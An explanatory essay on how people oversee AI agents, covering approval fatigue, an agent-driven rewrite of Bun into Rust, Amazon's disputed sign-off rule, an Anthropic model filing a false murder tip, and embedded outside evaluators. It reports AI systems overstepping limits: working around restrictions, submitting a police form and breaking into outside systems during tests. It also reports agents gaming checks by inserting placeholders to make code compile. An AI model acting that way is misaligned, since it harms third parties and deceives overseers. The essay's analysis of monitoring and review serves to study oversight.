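There is usually little to watch. According to jc-aiwiki, the median stretch of work lasted about 45 seconds. The longest stretches, about one in a thousand, grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. Few people will watch a screen that long when they could be doing something else, so the real check on these tasks probably comes at the end.

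The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which reprints part of the study, attributes some of the change to people adjusting the settings as they learned what Claude could do. Such trust may be well founded, but someone who has approved hundreds of harmless requests is in much the same position as the circuit-board inspectors who had found nothing new for an hour. One alternative is a sandbox, a closed-off area that limits what the agent can reach whether or not anyone is paying attention. Anthropic calls sandboxes safe but laborious to maintain, because each new capability needs configuring.

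The colleague who reviews the finished change sees that an automated reviewer has already passed it, which primes him to pass it too. Code reviewers may resist this better than nurses or inspectors do, since they can run the code and question the person who requested the change. A team could test this by hiding the automated review from half its reviewers until they finish, then comparing what the two groups found.

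### One engineer and a million lines

A single engineer can now be responsible for far more code than anyone could read. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes how he used AI agents to translate Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Bun has over 22 million downloads a month, and the Zig version had 535,496 lines of code. Zig requires programmers to manage the computer's memory by hand, while Rust rejects many memory mistakes before a program can run.

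Sumner estimated that a small team would need a year to rewrite Bun in Rust. That may have been optimistic, since The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes how a rewrite estimated at nine months can take more than two years. Sumner's rewrite took 11 days in May 2026, with up to 64 agents working at once. He had some interest in its success, because he works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he was using an Anthropic model that had not yet been released.

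At the peak, the agents wrote about 1,300 lines a minute. The finished change added more than a million lines, which would take someone reading 1,000 lines an hour about 1,000 hours, or half a working year. Sumner spent most of the 11 days reading the agents' reports rather than the code. When he found a fault, he changed the instructions that had produced it and let the agents redo the work. For example, when he told agents to get the code to compile, which it must do before it can run, some replaced the faulty parts with placeholders and others added long comments to defend their workarounds. He told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the practice stopped within a few hours.

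Two agents reviewed every line that another agent had written. They saw the changed code but not the writer's reasoning, and their instructions were to assume that the code was wrong. In one case, a reviewer found that code that had compiled and looked plausible would free memory while another component was still using it, and then free it a second time.

Hiding the writer's reasoning removes one source of shared mistakes, but the writer and both reviewers were Claude, so all three could misunderstand the same feature of Zig. The tests were a more independent check. Bun's existing test suite makes about a million checks on how the program behaves. The tests are written in a third language, so they could run on both the old and new versions, and the agents' misunderstandings could not have affected them unless an agent edited them. In the new version's first full run, 972 test files failed.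 Two days later, 23 still failed, and a day and a half after that, every test passed on Linux.

Tests catch only the problems somebody thought to test for. Bun was also an unusually favourable case, because a translation is supposed to behave exactly like the original, which was available for comparison. The online shop's checkout was supposed to change, and no existing test covered what should happen to prices at noon. An engineer who took on a million lines of changes like that would have much less to rely on.

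Claude Code has used the new version of Bun since 17 June, and Sumner writes that "barely anyone noticed". The programmer Simon Willison found traces of the new version in his own copy of Claude Code (Willison, 2026). A widespread failure is unlikely if so few people noticed the change, but rare memory faults can take months to be discovered.

Sumner could stop the agents at any time and was responsible for making sure the result worked. But he would usually learn of a bad line of code only if a test or a reviewing agent flagged it, and in that respect he was like Waymo's remote staff.

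### Amazon's disputed sign-off rule

When things go wrong, a natural response is to add a more senior person to the review. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* reports that Amazon's shopping site had several serious outages in one week in March 2026, including a six-hour failure that blocked millions of customers from checking out, accessing their accounts or seeing prices.

The Financial Times saw a briefing note for a meeting of Amazon's engineers about the outages, Ars Technica reported in *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026). The note described a "trend of incidents" in recent months, listed AI-assisted changes among the incidents' characteristics, and said that safeguards for some new uses of AI were not yet fully established. Junior and mid-level engineers would now need a senior engineer to sign off on all AI-assisted changes, according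 to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*.

Amazon gave a different account, telling Fortune (2026) that this was a regular weekly meeting, that only one of the incidents discussed was related to AI, and that none involved code written by AI. It also said junior and mid-level engineers did not need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes.

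The two accounts of the cause can be reconciled. Wharton reports that Amazon blamed an engineer who had acted on inaccurate information. A change can be AI-assisted without containing any AI-written code, because an engineer can rely on an AI tool's advice and still write every line himself. If the inaccurate information came from an AI tool, and the engineer had other information that contradicted it, he made a commission error.

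The accounts of the rule directly contradict each other. The newspaper had internal documents. Amazon knows its own rules, but it also has a reason to avoid suggesting that its AI tools were out of control. Perhaps managers introduced the rule only for some teams, but this is speculation.

Other companies will be tempted to have senior engineers approve AI-assisted changes, whatever Amazon did. A senior engineer may know things that the agent and the junior engineer do not, such as when the sales start, and is senior enough to refuse a change. But the senior engineer sees the change after others have approved it, and may not have time to study it. If ten engineers each submit five AI-assisted changes a day, reading each one for ten minutes takes more than eight hours.

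Some invented numbers show how little a signature could add. Suppose junior engineers catch 60 per cent of faulty changes themselves, and a senior who reads a change properly catches 80 per cent of the faults that remain:

| What the senior does | What the juniors catch | Faulty changes caught in total |
|---|---|---|
| There is no senior sign-off | 60% | 60% |
| Reads a quarter of the changes and signs the rest unread | 60% | 68% |
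| Reads a quarter, and the juniors relax because someone senior will look | 50% | 60% |
| Reads everything, though the juniors relax | 50% | 90% |

In the third row, the senior's signature records who approved the change but doesn't catch any more faults. That settles who must explain the change afterwards, but it could also put the blame on someone who had ten minutes to look. Requiring the signature is probably worthwhile only for changes that could take down large parts of the site, which are few enough for a senior to read properly. A company could check whether the requirement helps by counting the faults that seniors find after everyone else has approved.

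Even a careful senior engineer might have missed the cause of the incident Amazon described, because a reviewer sees the change but may never see the information that led an engineer to make it.

### A false tip about a murder

Some agent actions never come up for review. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder, though it had none. Anthropic had set the model to think up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

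The police learned of this from Anthropic on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). That was 81 days after the model sent the tip. *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the police complained that the company had not informed them for months.

Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) two days after informing the police. The report describes four kinds of behaviour, including submitting a sensitive form on a real website. In most of the cases, Claude could not complete a task as given and worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local agencies, all of which Anthropic notified. Anthropic says the cases had minimal impact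 and that it is changing its training to make them less likely.

The police could have seen the tip in their website's records, but it was marked as spam, so it never reached an investigator. The label kept detectives from wasting time on a false lead, but it also kept the tip from the people most likely to ask where it had come from.

No particular person at Anthropic had a reason to expect the tip, because the web page was random and the model had made up the task. Anyone who read a transcript of the run could have spotted the problem, but a search Anthropic made that summer shows that it has an enormous number of transcripts.

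The search concerned more serious incidents, in which Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a first scan of roughly 141,000 transcripts found three break-ins but missed a set of relevant transcripts. Staff came across that set in August, and it contained a fourth break-in, from January.

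Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Software picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. At one minute each, one person would have needed about 77 working years to review them. The search found the same four break-ins and nothing else as serious.

Finding all four again is reassuring, but a scan that caught only half of such incidents would still find all four about one time in 16. The reviewer was also Claude, as in the Bun rewrite. Finding no further incidents as serious as a break-in also doesn't rule out smaller ones. Anthropic considers the false tip and the other actions in its October report much less severe.

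The most likely explanation for the delay is that the evidence existed but nobody was assigned to look for that kind of mistake among so many records. By the time anyone looked, it was too late to stop the tip. An approval request would have been useful because a person who sees hundreds of requests to run tests may stop reading them, but would probably notice a request to send the police information about a murder.

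### Outside assessors inside the companies

Anthropic says its staff found the missing set of transcripts while assembling transcripts to share with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's request for records thus exposed a gap in the company's own search before METR had reviewed the transcripts.

On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". Six METR staff have company equipment, a workspace and the use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions but can require some redactions.

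METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR could share its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers move faster. METR was free to disclose the redactions and to say whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

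That openness helps readers know which conclusions they must take on trust. But METR says much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. People outside METR can't see that evidence, so they can't judge whether METR interpreted it correctly.

OpenAI announced its own arrangement on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the assessors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* details the terms of its six-week pilot, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will stay for four months.

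| Assessor | What it can see | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Much of what an employee can | Its conclusions, without the details that Anthropic redacts |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, including at least one for internal use only, with selected tests and many transcripts | Findings about released models only, subject to redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Models during training, testing and internal use, within agreed limits | Public reports, including an account of the limits on its work |

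OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said outside researchers would get "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive, and Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but thinks the pilot falls short of Altman's pledge (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026). OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027.

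Several of Transluce's terms protect its independence. It accepts no payment from OpenAI beyond the cost of computing, equipment and workspace, and it can run some of its own tests. But OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant any further access they request. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused.

The assessors have separate jobs, like the members of Hutchins's navigation team, so each has less reason to leave the work to the others. Apollo Research is looking for attempts by models to undermine the controls on them, while Transluce is examining how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception. The greater danger is probably that a problem falls outside all four agreements while the public assumes one of the assessors is watching for it.

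The terms Transluce lists do not give it the power to halt a training run or a release. It can notice and report a problem, but acting on it is up to OpenAI. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such assessments may achieve little if the findings have little influence on the companies' decisions.

Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive its unredacted findings. If Transluce finds a serious fault in a model that OpenAI uses only internally, it can tell the company and the committee, but it can't publish the result.
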